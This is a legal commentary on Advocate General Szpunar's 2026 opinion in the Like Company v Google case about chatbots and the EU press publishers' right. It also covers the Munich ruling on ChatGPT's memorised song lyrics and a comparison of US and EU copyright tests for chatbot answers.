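*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training because they were hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and Szpunar did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use Article 15 covers.

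He discussed training anyway, warning that some of these views were provisional. In his opinion, training is generally lawful under the directive's exception for text and data mining. That exception lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved the right. The exception does not cover what a chatbot shows its users because, as *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* points out, it does not mention the right of making available to the public.

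#### Getting past a barrier

Szpunar treated the copying of an article separately from the text of the chatbot's answer. Gemini uses RAG, so it may make technical copies of a page to answer a question. According to the CJEU's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), whether the publisher's right covers this copying depends partly on how the chatbot reached the article. If it got around an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, the publisher can object.

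This could make a company liable even if its chatbot's answer contains only facts, because the publisher would be objecting to the copy used to produce the answer rather than to the answer itself.

Measures that restrict either access or scraping count, so a free website could protect itself by blocking bots. A robots.txt file may not qualify, because Szpunar's condition, like section 1201 in the United States, requires an effective measure. Judge Stein refused to treat robots.txt as one because a crawler can ignore it. A firewall that blocks crawlers would be much more likely to qualify.

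#### Recognisable expression

If the chatbot accessed the article lawfully, Szpunar would then examine its answer. The publisher's right protects the way an article expresses the news, not the facts in it. He reasoned that the EU created the right in order to protect investment in producing press publications, without giving publishers a monopoly on the news.

An answer that only reports facts therefore does not infringe. An answer infringes if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, and reuses so much of it that the reader no longer needs the article. Changing the words does not by itself avoid infringement. Rijo describes an answer that follows the article's way of telling the story, much as Comline's translators did with Nikkei's articles.

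The CJEU had already used the idea of recognisability in *Pelham* (2019), where it held that a musician who samples a recording does not reproduce it if listeners cannot recognise the sample in the new piece. Szpunar, who was also the Advocate General in *Pelham*, adds a second requirement, that the answer must remove the need for the article. French and Italian law had used much the same idea to define very short extracts.

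That requirement must refer to readers' need for the article's expression, not just for the facts it reports. If Kozsó's fans want to know only whether he plans to bring dolphins to the lake, any accurate answer removes their need for the article. Szpunar cannot have meant that such an answer infringes, since he says that anyone may use facts. Judge Leval similarly distinguishes readers who want an author's account from readers who want a date. National judges will have to work out how to tell these two kinds of need apart.

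A single answer can infringe the right of reproduction. In Szpunar's view, a chatbot normally infringes the right of making an article available to the public only if it systematically gives recognisable versions of the article to people who ask about it. A publisher with one screenshot could therefore have a claim over that copy, but would need more tests to show a breach of the right of making available.

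#### Consent, and who is responsible

Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone implicitly allows chatbots to use them. Szpunar disagreed, mainly because Google uses the same bots to collect pages for its chatbot and its search engine, so blocking them "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines" (quoted in Schrepel, 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). Leaving a page open may therefore show only that the publisher wants readers to find it.

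Szpunar took a similar view on 19 November 2026 in another case, about a Belgian law on negotiations between publishers and platforms. According to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he thinks Article 15 does not apply when publishers themselves put their publications on an online service. But a company that reuses an article the publisher has already put online carries out a separate act, which the publisher can forbid or allow free of charge.

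The Hungarian court had also asked whether a chatbot's provider is responsible for reproducing an article when the user's instruction refers to it. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter it credibly and effectively. In American law, by contrast, the same dispute depends on volitional conduct and, since *Cox*, on whether a company intended its service to be used to infringe. Under Szpunar's rule, a company that neither wanted nor chose the copying could still be liable if its safeguards were poor.

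#### Why Like Company would probably lose on its own example

Szpunar thought that the dolphin summary did not appear to infringe, and there are good reasons for that view. The website has no paywall, so Gemini did not have to get around one. The information that appeared in both the summary and the article was the singer's plan, which is a fact. Gemini invented much of the rest, such as the dimensions of a pool, and could not have copied those details from the article, which never mentioned a pool.

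It is not even certain that Gemini used the article. Szpunar presumes that it did, which was enough to make the questions relevant. A model that found little or nothing on the page might be expected to invent details, but chatbots also add false details to pages they have read.

The result is a little perverse, because a reader who believed Gemini's false answer had no more reason to visit the website than a reader of an accurate summary, and was also misinformed. But the press publishers' right does not provide a remedy for false statements, and losing a visitor is not enough to establish infringement without recognisable copying.

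Schrepel adds that Szpunar thought Google seemed to have suitable measures in place, which would also help Google on the question of responsibility. Like Company might do better with other examples, if it has any. It would need to show an answer that closely followed an article, alongside the article itself.

### Objections to the opinion

Szpunar's opinion was only partly a defeat for Google, though news reports such as Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) tended to present it as one. He rejected Google's argument about consent and accepted that chatbot answers can infringe copyright. But he also protected the restating of facts, regarded training as generally lawful and doubted the only example in the case.

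The most detailed criticism is about the market for news. Schrepel counts 34 claims in the opinion about prices, licensing, traffic and similar matters, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers will be in "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need the news. Schrepel replies that Szpunar's own reason for rejecting implied consent suggests the opposite. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks its place in search, and a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another.

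French experience supports Schrepel. When France introduced the press publishers' right in 2019, Google said it would stop showing extracts from French publications unless their publishers let it use them for free, and most agreed. Publishers got serious negotiations only after the competition authority ordered Google to negotiate in 2020. The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for not negotiating in good faith, and another €250 million in 2024, partly because it had used publishers' articles for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, without telling them. Schrepel notes that Szpunar cites no competition authority, although several have studied these negotiations and the European Commission was already investigating Google over the same conduct.

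This criticism weakens Szpunar's claim to have struck a fair balance more than it weakens his reading of Article 15, because whether an answer reuses an article's expression does not depend on either side's bargaining power. The bargaining problem may need a remedy in competition law, such as the separate opt-out that the British regulator proposed in January 2026.

Another of the 34 claims is that chatbots may send readers to the press instead of replacing it. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests otherwise for AI Overviews, but there is less evidence about chatbots such as Gemini.

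Other scholars worry instead about too much licensing. Before the opinion, the European Copyright Society, a group of academics, warned in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could leave Europe buying AI as a service from foreign multinationals and still not ensure that creators consented or received a fair share of the money. Experts quoted in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026) expect more licensing because chatbots need fresh news. Szpunar's rule probably leaves more room for unlicensed AI than the Society feared, since a company that avoids barriers and restates only facts would not need a licence under Article 15.

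After the March hearing, Guadamuz (2026) raised a different concern in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, calling one of Szpunar's lines of questioning "particularly problematic". The title refers to the possibility that the case would end the distinction between what goes into a model and what comes out. The opinion ultimately treated training and answers separately, but under the rule about paywalls, a chatbot's inputs can matter even when its answer is harmless.

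The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges often follow an Advocate General's advice, but they can reject it or decide the case on narrower grounds. At the end of November 2026, Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as under deliberation. Once the CJEU rules, the Budapest court will apply its interpretation to the facts, and courts elsewhere in the EU will have to follow that interpretation in similar cases.

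### Memorised lyrics in Munich

Szpunar could treat training as hypothetical because Like Company had no sign that Gemini's model contained its articles. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had much better evidence against OpenAI. ChatGPT responded to simple prompts with the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Helene Fischer's "Atemlos".

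The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that text fixed in a model's weights is a copy if someone can extract it, even though the weights are only numbers. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining covers copies made to prepare and analyse training data, but not lasting copies of whole lyrics in the model, because these go beyond analysis and affect the songwriters' ability to exploit their work.

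The court also found that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, since the original elements of the lyrics were recognisable in them. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible because they had typed the prompts. The judges held OpenAI responsible, because it had chosen the training data and built the models, and the prompts were too simple to determine what the answers would say. GEMA lost only its claim that ChatGPT had harmed songwriters' reputations by attributing altered lyrics to them.

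European courts disagree about whether a model can itself be a copy. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store any of Getty's photographs. The two courts started from different ideas of what it means for a model to contain a work, although their rulings are not direct opposites, since the model in the Munich case reproduced lyrics nearly intact.

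At the hearing in Like Company's case, a CJEU judge asked whether Google accepted that its models might memorise text. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded nobody could completely rule this out with a statistical system, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced the publisher's articles. The Munich court had such evidence for the nine songs.

The Munich judgment was not final when the court issued it. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps. An appeal would go to Munich's Higher Regional Court, which could ask the CJEU how the text and data mining exception applies to memorised works.

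### The same answers under American and European tests

The table compares how American copyright law and Szpunar's reading of Article 15 apply to possible outputs based on the invented story about the Calder Street swimming pool, and to Gemini's dolphin summary. For Article 15, it treats the newspaper as established in the EU.

| Output | US copyright | Article 15, on Szpunar's reading |
|---|---|---|
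| Gemini's dolphin summary | Probably not substantially similar | Probably no infringement |
| Reordered list of facts about the pool, from an open page | Not substantially similar | The list does not infringe |
| The same list, fetched by getting past a paywall | List still not similar; the fetched copy needs a defence, and the bypass may break section 1201 | The fetched copy infringes |
| Sentence-by-sentence paraphrase | Probably similar, but fair use might excuse it | Probably infringes |
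| The article's opening sentence | Possibly similar, but fair use might excuse it | Possibly a "very short extract", outside the right |

European and US law treat the facts almost identically. Advocate General Szpunar would presumably have rejected the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over ChatGPT's bulleted summaries, as Judge Stein did. Neither test requires near-verbatim copying, so the paraphrase is at risk of infringing under both.

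In the United States, whether a chatbot's answer replaces the article for readers matters only at the fair use stage, where the company has the burden of proof. Szpunar makes replacement part of the infringement test, so a publisher would probably have to prove it. On this point, his test is harder for publishers to meet than the American test of substantial similarity.

The next stage is easier for rightsholders in Europe than in the United States. An American company that has copied too much can still argue that its purpose was transformative. In Europe, a company whose use meets Szpunar's test for infringement can rely only on the listed exceptions, and the quotation exception is an awkward fit for a paraphrase that presents a journalist's story as the chatbot's own answer.

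Ordinary European copyright is different because, under *Infopaq*, an extract can infringe if it is creative enough, even if it does not replace the original. The opening sentence about the pool might count as a very short extract under Article 15 and still be creative enough that copying it infringes the reporter's copyright. A European court would also give less weight to the "total concept and feel" that American judges sometimes compare. In December 2025, the CJEU held in a furniture dispute that similar overall impressions are not enough and that the work's creative elements must be recognisable in the copy.

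Novelists would have to rely on ordinary copyright, since Article 15 protects only the press. If George R.R. Martin sued in Germany or France over ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones*, the court would have to decide whether the characters and plot in the summary were recognisable as his creation. OpenAI would have no general fair use defence.
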